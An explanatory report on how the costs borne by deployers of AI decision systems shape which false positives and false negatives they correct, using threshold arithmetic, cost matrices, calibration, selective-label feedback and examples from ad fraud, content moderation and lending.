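# How deployer incentives decide which kinds of AI errors get corrected

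## Two kinds of error and four ways to correct them

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions such as which advertisements to run, which insurance claims to pay and which requests a chatbot should answer. These systems make two kinds of error: they act against something they should have let through, or they let through something they should have stopped. The organisation running the system can usually reduce either kind, but its budget is limited and the two rarely cost it the same amount. An advertising platform loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, but when it lets a swindler advertise, it keeps the swindler's money and most of the loss falls on people who answer the advertisement. Such differences may determine which errors the organisation corrects.

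That organisation is the *deployer*, which the EU's AI Act defines as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use (European Commission, *Article 3*). A *provider* develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One company can be both. The Act's preamble acknowledges that using a system can affect people other than the deployer (European Commission, *Recital 13*), and most of the problems involve those people.

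A *positive* is a case where the system acts against something, such as by banning an account, denying a claim, proposing a face as a match for a suspect, or refusing a request. Unlike in ordinary speech, a positive is therefore usually bad for the person affected. A *false positive*, or false alarm, is an action the system should not have taken. A *false negative*, or miss, is a case the system let pass but should have acted on. A lender that counts loan approvals as positives would swap the two names, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which outcome the deployer counts as positive.

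### One thousand advertisers

Suppose a platform has 1,000 advertisers, of whom 100 are fraudsters. Its AI system bans 60 accounts. Of these, 57 belong to fraudsters and 3 to honest businesses. (The numbers are made up.)

| | System bans | System lets pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 57 (true positives) | 43 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest advertisers | 3 (false positives) | 897 (true negatives) | 900 |
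| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that deserve a flag, here 10%. The other definitions follow Google's developer guide. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, here 57 of 60, or 95%. *Recall* is the share of deserving cases that the system flagged, here 57 of 100, or 57%. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were correct, here 954 of 1,000 (57 bans plus 897 non-bans), or 95.4%.

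The platform could truthfully advertise 95% precision and 95.4% accuracy while 43 of the 100 fraudsters keep trading. Accuracy is the weaker claim, because a system that never banned anyone would be 90% accurate on this population. In Google's more extreme example, 1% of cases are positive, so a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless.

Accuracy also doesn't show which way a system errs. A second system could ban 140 of the same advertisers, 97 of them fraudsters and 43 honest. It would make 46 mistakes, as many as the first system, and score the same 95.4%. An honest advertiser would much prefer the first system, and a potential fraud victim the second.

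Real models show the same pattern. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave a set of language models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign, and asked each model whether to flag them. Gemma-2-9B was right 82.7% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed under 8% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the benign items and missed 25% of the harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Newer models have long since overtaken these small ones, so the rates are no guide to what current systems achieve, but they still show that models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors.

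The same mistakes can also look large or small depending on what the deployer divides them by. Three wrongful bans are 5% of all bans but only 0.3% of all advertisers. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content people produced in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook, so about one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. The periods differ slightly, but the figures are compatible because Meta takes no action on the great majority of posts.

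### Trading one error for the other

Most of these systems estimate how likely each case is to deserve action, and act on every case that scores above a *threshold*. If the advertising platform lowers its threshold, the system might ban 120 accounts, 80 of them fraudulent. That would stop 23 more fraudsters than before but also ban 37 more honest businesses. Accuracy would drop to 94%, though the people spared a fraud might not consider the result worse. The tutorial *Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes the extreme case, a threshold of zero, at which the system flags everything and so catches every true case but wrongs everybody else.

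Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to transfer an injured patient. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* describes it using signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty. Patients are placed along a line from lightly to gravely hurt, as the doctor perceives them. Those who need a transfer form one hump on the line, those who don't form another, and the humps overlap. The doctor transfers everyone beyond a certain point, and moving that point only exchanges misses for false alarms. To reduce both, the doctor has to get better at distinguishing the two groups, which moves the humps apart.

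A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. On the advertising platform, it might ban 80 accounts, 78 of them fraudulent, which would cut wrongful bans from 3 to 2 and missed fraudulent accounts from 43 to 22. Meta (2026) reported a gain of this kind from early tests of newer AI systems, which caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The result covers only one category, which Meta chose to publicise, but it shows that reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other.

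If a deployer's published miss rate rises, that rate alone can't show whether someone raised the threshold or the model got worse. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* makes this complaint about triage statistics, which mix up the ability to distinguish patients with the readiness to act when in doubt. False alarms help to separate the two explanations. If they fell over the same period and the mix of cases stayed about the same, a higher threshold is the likelier explanation. If they rose too, the model probably got worse.

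### What each correction costs, and whom it helps

A deployer that wants fewer errors can move the threshold, improve the model, change the procedure around the model (the written rule or human review), or reverse individual decisions afterward.

An engineer can move the threshold by changing a number, but this produces more errors of the other kind. A higher threshold helps honest advertisers and increases the platform's sales, but it also lets through more fraudsters, who cheat more people. A lower threshold has the opposite effects. The best setting for the deployer depends on how much each kind of error costs it, and that setting may not be the best for everyone else.

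Improving the model takes labelled examples, computing power and skilled staff, and the work may fail. In principle a better model helps both groups, but the deployer still has to pick a threshold for it and can use the whole gain to reduce only one kind of error. The improved advertising system could catch the same 57 fraudsters as before with no wrongful bans, or keep the 3 wrongful bans and catch perhaps 81 fraudsters.

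Changing the written rule takes little drafting and can remove errors without altering a single decision, because the rule defines what counts as an error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models against several written criteria for unsafe content. Under one criterion, blocking a user's request that merely mentions a harmful procedure counts as a false positive, although the paper acknowledges that the block would be desirable in many real moderation settings. Similarly, a platform that narrows its definition of fraud will immediately report fewer misses, but this benefits people only if the old definition was too wide.

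Human review costs money for every case. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos. Using the models cost between $25 and $459, and all of them were cheaper than the human reviewers. (The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening to advertisers.) Review also helps some models more than others. Hu tried sending a human the half of the items about which each model was least confident. Gemma's error rate on the remaining items fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo still got about a quarter of its remaining items wrong because it was often confident and mistaken. Where reviewers work in the process matters as much as how many there are. Someone who checks bans before they take effect can only prevent false positives. Catching misses requires checking the cases that the system has already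 allowed, and there are usually far more of those.

Meta used several of these corrections together in early 2025. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company then switched off automated systems that erred too often, added signals to others, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within about a quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first rise to a spike in March and the second partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

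The trade-off was visible, though small by these measures. The halving needs careful interpretation because Meta was describing the number of mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that this number changes with the amount of enforcement even when precision stays the same. A company that removes half as much content with the same precision also halves its wrongful removals.

Reversing single decisions is the narrowest correction. It takes some staff time for each complaint and helps the person who complained, but only after the harm. Unless someone uses the result to correct the model or the rule, the next person in the same position gets the same wrong decision. A drop in reversals also means little by itself. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a deployer can produce one by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals.

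### What decides which error gets the effort

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiteering from the pandemic. According to Douek (2021) in *Governing Online Speech*, its automated systems blocked volunteers who were organising to sew masks for medical staff, and also let through scammers' mask advertisements, from which Facebook kept earning money. Douek concludes that error is unavoidable at this scale, and that the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. When a deployer could work on either kind of error, what decides which one it works on?

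If incentives decide which errors get corrected, a deployer will work on the ones that harm its own interests. Two interview studies give some direct evidence of how engineers choose. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) draws on interviews with people who build and run machine-learning systems. Successful teams agreed on a product metric with managers, analysts or customers, and moved an experiment towards release only if it improved that metric. Some organisations gave extra weight to important customers when they evaluated a model. In such a process, an error that doesn't affect the metric is unlikely to get attention, however much it hurts someone outside the company. However, *Angler* (2023), which draws on interviews with practitioners at Apple, found that they often considered how different failures would affect users. Both studies rely on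 what people said about their own work. Their findings are compatible, since an engineer can care about users and still need the metric to improve before anything ships.

The weight given to each kind of error can largely determine which model is chosen, even when nobody intends harm. Hu compared the costs of running general-purpose models under different assumptions about how common harmful content is and how much each error matters. When the two errors counted equally and harmful content made up 5% or less of the total, OLMo had the lowest cost, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. Harmful items were so rare that even a very high miss rate produced few misses. When misses counted ten times as much, models with lower miss rates did better.

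Outsiders often can't tell why a company corrects an error. Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year by replacing human reviewers with language models, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models make 13% fewer enforcement errors than humans and find 10% more actual violations. Both motives could be real. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites staff accounts from the Guardian that wrongful removals have become harder to get fixed, which could be true even if the average decision has improved.

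Incentives also have rivals as an explanation, and a fair judge has to keep them open.

Sometimes the deployer can't do better yet. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the false positives from one test dataset, and suggested that the filter may rely too heavily on swearing as a sign of hate. The dataset is full of swearing anyway, so the figure is only suggestive. Faults also cause errors, as when a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a short time in late 2025. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that in the autumn of 2026 the company blamed system errors for restrictions on the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. An outsider who sees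 only the restriction cannot tell a bug from an error that nobody bothered to fix. Technical limits explain why errors exist better than they explain why the errors lean one way, because a threshold is easy to move. The exception is a model that is confidently wrong about some kind of case, where no reasonable threshold would help.

Legal duties can take away a deployer's choice about which errors to correct. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted over 84 million items in Indonesia under local rules on gambling content that required it to act automatically and at scale. If some of those restrictions were wrong, Indonesian law is the first part of the explanation. Laws that only fine deployers for one kind of error still work through incentives, because they change the deployer's costs.

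People disagree in good faith about which error is worse. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and limited automated flagging to the most severe violations, FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change, arguing that automated flagging will always produce false positives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also wanted fewer mistakes, but it condemned the new rules for leaving anti-trans abuse on the platforms. The two groups largely agreed about wrongful removals but disagreed about the rule, and therefore about which of the remaining posts should have been removed. Douek thinks most questions in writing such rules have no right answer.

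This last rival explanation is the hardest to rule out, because a deployer that sincerely thinks wrongful bans are worse than missed fraud will set the same threshold as one that merely finds them more expensive. The two would act differently only where following the principle would cost money. A sincere deployer would give a small advertiser the same benefit of the doubt as a large one, so *selective enforcement*, which means applying one written rule more strictly to some people than to others, would be hard to reconcile with the principle.

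## Calculate the threshold that the deployer's costs imply

An organisation can calculate its best threshold if it knows how much each kind of error costs it. An outsider can estimate those costs and do the same calculation, then repeat it with the costs to everyone and compare the two thresholds. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the method for decisions where one kind of error costs more than the other.

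### The cost matrix and the rule

Elkan starts with a table, the *cost matrix*, that gives a cost for each combination of decision and truth. For the advertising platform it looks like this:

| | Advertiser is a fraudster | Advertiser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bans | cost of a correct ban | c_FP, cost of a false positive |
| Platform lets pass | c_FN, cost of a false negative | cost of a correct pass |

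Let p be the probability that a particular advertiser is a fraudster, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. The rule then follows in four steps.

1. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of banning is (1 − p) × c_FP.
2. Letting the advertiser pass is a mistake only if it is a fraudster. The expected cost is p × c_FN.
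3. The platform should ban when banning costs no more than letting pass: (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.
4. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the platform should ban when **p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)**.

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% if the two errors cost the same and 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. At 10%, the deployer should act against many people who are probably innocent. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because p already reflects it.

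When correct decisions also have costs or benefits, as they often do, c_FP is how much worse a wrongful ban is than a correct pass, and c_FN is how much worse a miss is than a correct ban. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that using these differences leaves every decision unchanged.

Analysts can easily count the same money twice when estimating these costs. Elkan criticises a well-known dataset of German loan applicants whose cost table charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for accepting a bad one. Refusing either kind of applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash, so the profit from a good customer should be entered as a gain from approval, not as a cost of refusal. The bank's totals are therefore wrong in the published table, but the table still gives the right threshold for refusal, a one in six chance that the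 applicant is bad. An analyst who entered the profit both as a loss when the bank refuses a good customer and as a gain when it accepts one would get two in seven. Anyone estimating what a platform loses by banning a paying advertiser could easily make the same mistake.

### Private and social thresholds

The *private cost* of an error is what it costs the deployer, net of anything the deployer earns from it. The *social cost* is what it costs everyone, the deployer included. Suppose that a wrongful ban costs the platform $190, mostly in lost profit, and costs the advertiser another $10, because it can soon advertise elsewhere. A missed fraudster costs the platform $10 after subtracting what the fraudster paid for advertisements, and costs the victims $590. (These numbers are invented, and the fraudster's takings don't count as a benefit to anyone.)

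| | False positive | False negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private costs | $190 | $10 | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| Social costs | $200 | $600 | 200 / 800 = 25% |

If an account has a 60% chance of being fraudulent, banning it costs the platform $76 on average (40% of $190) and letting it pass costs $6, so the platform lets it pass. For everyone together, banning it costs $80 and letting it pass costs $360. Whenever the chance of fraud is between 25% and 95%, letting the account pass is cheaper for the platform but more expensive for everyone together.

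These costs can also be applied to the 1,000 advertisers from the earlier example, 100 of them fraudsters.

| Policy | Wrongful bans | Missed fraudsters | Private cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban nobody | 0 | 100 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Original system, 60 bans | 3 | 43 | $1,000 | $26,400 |
| Lower threshold, 120 bans | 40 | 20 | $7,800 | $20,000 |
| Better model, 80 bans | 2 | 22 | $600 | $13,600 |

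The original system saves the platform nothing compared with banning nobody, because the 57 correct bans save it $570 and the 3 wrongful ones cost it $570. Yet those bans cut the total cost to everyone by more than half. Lowering the threshold adds 60 bans, of which 23 (38%) are correct. That share is above the social threshold but far below the private one, so the change costs the platform $6,800 but saves $6,400 overall, net of the platform's loss.

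If fraudsters spend so much on advertisements that the platform earns a net $5 from each one it misses, the private cost of a miss becomes −$5 and the threshold becomes 190 / 185, or about 103%. No probability is that high, so the platform never bans anyone voluntarily. Even when it is certain that a user is a fraudster, it earns $5 more by keeping the user than by banning them. More generally, Elkan shows that the cheapest policy is to flag nothing if a miss costs no more than a correct catch and a false alarm costs more than a correct pass. Better evidence of fraud can't change the platform's decision, but a fine for each miss could.

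The short formula is misleading if the platform earns even more from each missed fraudster. At $200 each, it gives a threshold of minus 1,900%, which seems to mean that the platform should ban everyone. The inequality in step 3 still correctly shows that it should ban nobody.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs scores that are real probabilities. *Calibration* means that about 80% of the cases scored 80%, for example, turn out to be true cases. Suppose the platform's model is overconfident, and only 80% of the accounts it scores at 95% are fraudulent. Banning an account with that score costs the platform $38 on average, and letting it pass costs $8, so a platform that trusts the score loses an average of $30 more per account than if it had let the account pass.

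Training data can cause this problem. Fraud is rare, so engineers may train a model on equal numbers of fraudsters and honest advertisers. In that training set, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the account is fraudulent. On a platform where only 10% of advertisers are fraudsters, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this account fall to about 2 to 1, or 68%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction. It assumes that only the proportion of fraudsters differs, and that fraudsters look the same in both populations, as do honest advertisers.

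Guard models, which screen chatbot requests and answers, vary widely in calibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that existing guard models were overconfident, and even the better ones had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a gap of only 4.3 points for a guard that outputs just a label, and 1.5 points after a single rescaling of its scores. But a guard that reasons before it answers put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves its operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. When at most 1% of harmless content could be flagged, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

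If a model ranks cases correctly but its percentages are wrong, the deployer can try different thresholds on past cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng describe this method, and Elkan recommends something similar for an older type of classifier whose scores are too extreme. The method helps little with a guard that gives nearly every case one of two scores. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) points out that rescaling scores leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can't repair a model that ranks them badly.

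The rule also requires knowing the costs, though moderate mistakes in estimating them may not matter much. If the private cost of a wrongful ban were anywhere from $90 to $290, the platform's threshold would lie between 90% and 97%. Leaving out a whole group of victims matters far more, as the difference between the 95% and 25% thresholds shows. When costs are known only roughly, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends judging a classifier over the range of thresholds that might be relevant, such as 5% to 20%, instead of all possible thresholds.

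Engineers sometimes build the costs into training instead, by penalising one kind of error more heavily. Elkan advised against this for the standard methods of the time and preferred to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterward. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches on chest X-rays and photographs. In one test they gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other findings. Training without the weights and applying them to the finished predictions reduced the weighted error measure by 7% compared with training with them. Across seven comparisons the average reduction ranged from 1% to 27%, and the final classifications were about as good or slightly better. They argue that heavy weights push all the predictions upward, which reduces the benefit of learning to tell the cases apart.

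Applying the costs after training also makes oversight easier, because an auditor can ask to see the threshold that reflects the trade-off. Cost weights used during training are hard to detect from outside.

### When costs differ from case to case

So far every wrongful ban has cost the same. Elkan gives a payment example in which the costs depend on the amount. Refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. Putting these figures into the rule gives a different threshold for each size of payment:

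| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 4% |
| $10,000 | 2% |

Here the bank bears the fraud losses, so its caution grows with the size of the payment. The advertising platform, by contrast, loses more from a wrongful ban when the advertiser is bigger. Suppose a miss always costs it $10, while a wrongful ban costs $10 for a tiny advertiser and $1,990 for a big one. Its thresholds would be 50% for the tiny advertiser and 99.5% for the big one. A platform that followed its private costs closely would enforce the same written rule less strictly for more valuable customers. Counting everyone's losses could easily justify a lower threshold for big advertisers instead, since a fraudster with a large budget reaches more victims.

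### From a threshold back to the costs

The rule also works in reverse. A deployer that acts only above a threshold t treats a false positive as t / (1 − t) times as costly as a miss. A 25% threshold implies a ratio of one third, and a 50% threshold a ratio of 1. A deployer that bans only above 95%, as Meta reportedly did with suspected scam advertisers, treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as costly as a missed fraudster. At high thresholds, small increases raise the ratio sharply, so moving from 95% to 99% lifts it from 19 to 99. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* describes net benefit, a measure that uses the same conversion to set how many correct flags one false alarm cancels out.

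The ratio can help challenge a platform that says it takes fraud as seriously as wrongful bans, yet bans only at 95%. But the inference can be wrong for several reasons.

A system with a published precision of 95% could have a threshold much lower than 95%, because precision is an average over everything the system flagged, including the near-certain cases.

The scores may be uncalibrated. If a score of 95% actually corresponds to a 68% probability, as in the training example above, the deployer is in effect weighting false positives about twice as heavily as misses. It intended that ratio only if it knew the scores were off; otherwise it intended 19. Weighting errors differently during training causes a similar problem. By Elkan's formula, engineers who include each honest advertiser 19 times in the training data can use a 50% threshold and get roughly the same bans as with a 95% threshold.

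A legal or contractual limit may have set the threshold. For example, a bank might have to refuse fewer than 5% of honest applicants and catch as much fraud as it can within that limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) calculates the cost ratio that such a limit implies for bank-account fraud. It warns that the link between costs and thresholds doesn't always hold in practice, and that the ratio depends on the model. A new model can meet the same limit at a different threshold, which changes the implied ratio even if costs stay the same.

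Milder actions can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose a payment company loses $5 when it wrongly blocks a payment and $20 when it misses a fraud. If it can only block or allow, it should block when the probability of fraud, p, is above 5 / 25, or 20%. Now suppose it can also send payments to a human reviewer who costs $1 and is always right. Blocking automatically is cheaper than review only when (1 − p) × $5 is below $1, so automatic blocking starts at 80%. Payments below 5% go straight through. Someone who saw only the 80% threshold would conclude that a false positive costs the company four times as much as a miss, when in fact a miss costs four times as much as a false positive. An overseer therefore needs to know what happens to cases just below a threshold before drawing any conclusion from it.

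### Why accuracy may not pay

The costs that a deployer bears from errors also determine how much it will spend on a better model. The improved model in the table prevents one wrongful ban and 21 misses compared with the original system. That is worth $190 + $210 = $400 to the platform and $12,800 to everyone combined. If the model costs $1,000, the platform won't buy it, because the platform would save only $400, even though the total savings would be almost thirteen times the price.

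Private costs also influence which improvements engineers work on. Suppose one project would prevent 10 wrongful bans and another would catch 100 more fraudsters. The platform would choose the first, which is worth $1,900 to it, over the second, which is worth $1,000. For everyone together, the first is worth $2,000 and the second $60,000. If the platform instead earns $5 from each missed fraudster, it has no reason to buy a better fraud detector, because it wouldn't act on the results.

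Economic models of advertising-funded businesses show related effects. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), higher advertising revenue leads a platform to show its content to more people and invest less in the content's quality. Reaching more people makes quality less profitable because the platform has to let its users keep more of the value. That model is about content quality, so it is only a parallel to a classifier's accuracy. Two other models deal with accuracy directly.

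### Advertising against subscriptions

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, modelled a single social media platform that decides which posts to remove. Users' views are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). People with more extreme views enjoy posting more, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. Users also dislike having their own posts removed. People join only if they expect to be better off. An advertising-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform sets a fee, so it cares about both the number of users and how much they will pay.

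With perfect technology, the platform removes everything above some cut-off. The advertising platform moderates under a wider range of conditions than the subscription platform, but less strictly when both moderate. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, its formulas give a cut-off of 0.71 under advertising and 0.41 under subscription. A planner maximising users' total welfare would choose 0.61, so the advertising platform leaves up too much and the subscription platform removes too much.

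In the next step of the model, the technology can make mistakes. One accuracy setting governs both kinds of error, so a more accurate system misses fewer extreme posts and removes fewer acceptable ones. If perfect accuracy is free, the planner always prefers it, and so does the subscription platform, because it can charge its users for the improvement. Even then, the advertising platform may prefer imperfect accuracy if removal does users little harm, because mistakes allow some extreme users to stay, and these users can outnumber the mild users who leave. If removal harms users enough, the advertising platform also prefers perfect accuracy.

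This result shows only what can happen, and part of the proof relies on numerical checks. The model leaves out rival platforms and harm to people who don't use the platform. Advertisers may pay less to appear beside extreme content, and the authors say their results hold only if this effect is small. They also compared the written rules of 103 platforms and found that advertising-funded ones tended to have less restrictive policies. This fits the first part of the theory, but written rules don't show how accurately platforms enforce them.

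### A marketplace that certifies its sellers

*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale and labels each seller as good, meaning they deliver what the buyer paid for, or bad. Buyers see only the label but know how reliable it is, and they buy if they expect to gain. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

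The paper counts certification as the positive outcome, so it calls a bad seller labelled good a false positive. In this report, a positive is an action against someone, so letting a bad seller pass is a false negative and labelling a good seller bad is a false positive.

If accuracy costs nothing and the marketplace never mislabels a good seller, its revenue stays the same as its miss rate rises, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, sellers earn more by cheating than by being honest, buyers stop trusting the labels, and revenue falls to zero. With the values in one of the paper's illustrations, the marketplace could certify up to 46% of bad sellers without losing revenue. Buyers would lose nothing either, because in this special case the paper's formula puts the share of good sellers at 100%, leaving no bad sellers to certify.

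The result is more troubling in the more realistic case, where the marketplace mislabels some good sellers. Suppose it correctly certifies 90% of them and the other values stay the same. As the miss rate rises from 0 to 40%, the calculated share of visits that end in a sale rises from 91.5% to 91.9%, while the average buyer's gain falls by 12%. The marketplace earns very little from the extra misses, but it has no financial reason to prevent them. When accuracy costs money, the most profitable policy can even be to pay to make bad sellers harder to recognise.

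The result changes if the marketplace can set its own commission. A high commission leaves honest sellers with thin margins, so they survive only if the labels favour them clearly enough. Paying for accurate labels may then be the marketplace's most profitable choice. The model leaves out competing marketplaces, repeat purchases and reputations, all of which might hurt a careless marketplace sooner.

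### Reputation and competition

These omissions matter because reputation and competition are the best reason to doubt the whole argument. A platform loses users when it is full of fraud, and it loses honest businesses to its rivals when it bans them. If the deployer expects such losses, its private costs already include much of the harm to others. Both models include some of these losses, since users leave Liu and colleagues' platform when they dislike what they read, and buyers leave a marketplace whose labels they can't trust.

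Even an imperfect reputation effect can make a large difference. In the invented example, suppose the platform loses future business worth a tenth of the victims' $590. The private cost of a miss rises from $10 to $69, and the threshold falls from 95% to 73%. If the platform loses half of the $590, the threshold falls to 38%, not far from the social threshold. An estimate that counts only this quarter's revenue could therefore greatly exaggerate the conflict.

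How much of an error's cost reaches the deployer depends on who suffers the error and what they can do about it. Subscribers can cancel, but a person who is refused a public benefit can't take the claim to a competing government, and someone wrongly matched to a suspect's photograph was never a customer of the police. Competition can also widen the gap between the deployer's losses and the victims' losses, because a platform that competes mainly for advertisers has more reason to avoid offending them than to protect the people who see the ads. The platform also loses no business from a fraud victim who blames only the swindler or never learns which platform's checks failed.

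## Find out which errors the deployer can see

When a bank approves a loan to someone who later defaults, it learns of its mistake from the missed payments, but when it rejects someone who would have repaid, it never finds out, because there is no loan to repay. Both mistakes cost the bank money, so it has a reason to correct both. Many deployers don't know how often they are wrong, partly because of their own decisions, although the threshold calculations assumed that they do.

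*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines this difficulty. A *label* is the recorded right answer for a case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and engineers use labels to train and test models. Labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant skips a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Lending has *one-sided feedback*, meaning that only one of the two possible decisions, approving the loan, produces a label.

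The hidden errors can also be false negatives. A tax office that audits suspicious returns learns the truth only about the returns it flags, so it doesn't see the fraud it missed. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without confirmed fraud as unknown instead of clean, since some of them were never audited. If audits confirm only 60% of all fraud, a group with a true fraud rate of 10% will have a recorded rate of 6%, and a model that counts unconfirmed cases as clean will learn the lower rate.

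### How retraining can preserve an error

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of a model that never corrects itself, even as new data arrive. In the example, 100 people apply for loans and all of them would repay, but only 10 have a long credit history.

1. The bank's model has one adjustable weight, on credit history. A positive weight raises the scores of the 10 and lowers those of the other 90, so the bank approves only the 10.
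2. All 10 repay. The bank records ten successes and no errors.
3. The bank retrains the model on those 10 loans. Everyone in the data has a long history and repaid, so training pushes the weight as high as it can go.
4. The new model rejects the same 90 people with more confidence than before, and the next round goes the same way.

With all 100 outcomes, training would have cut the weight to zero and the bank would have approved everyone. This is a worst case, because real models have more than one weight and real banks turn away many people who would have defaulted. But a bank still can't learn whether people without long histories would have repaid by looking only at loans to people with them.

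*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data that lenders rarely collect. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it approved in the normal way, so its screening was useful. Still, about a third of the random borrowers repaid. Monedo would have approved some of them anyway, but it would probably have rejected others.

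Testing a model only on approved customers also makes it look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test put the share of bad loans among approvals at 1.4%, when the true figure was about 21%. To correct this, they keep rejected applicants in the test, assign them random outcomes based on their estimated risk, and average the results over many draws. In the journal version, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) estimated that this could raise a lender's expected return per dollar lent by up to 5.76 percentage points, compared with 2.07 points for correcting the training data.

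Retraining can even make a model worse. Stripe, which processes online payments, blocked payments that its model scored above 50 out of 100. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, reports that the company retrained the model a year later with the same method and got much poorer results. Stripe couldn't see how blocked payments would have turned out, so the new training data lacked the frauds that the old model had blocked. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, published by PyData, a model trained this way becomes biased towards the kinds of fraud its predecessor missed. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says that this wasn't the reason for such a large drop in performance.

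### Map who notices each error

An overseer can find hidden errors by asking four questions about each kind of error. Who does it hurt? Do they know it happened? Can they complain? Does the complaint reach the people who tune the system? Here are the answers for a bank that uses AI to approve or decline payments on its cards.

| | Honest payment declined (false positive) | Fraudulent payment allowed (false negative) |
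|---|---|---|
| Who loses? | The cardholder, the shop and the bank, which misses its fee | The bank, the shop or the cardholder, depending on the liability rules |
| Do they know? | The cardholder knows that the payment failed; the bank and the shop can't be sure it was honest | The cardholder usually sees it on a statement, perhaps weeks later |
| Can they complain? | Yes, but it is easier to use another card | Yes, and they have money to recover |
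| Does it reach the people who tune the system? | Only if someone records the call as an error | Usually, because the dispute supplies a label |

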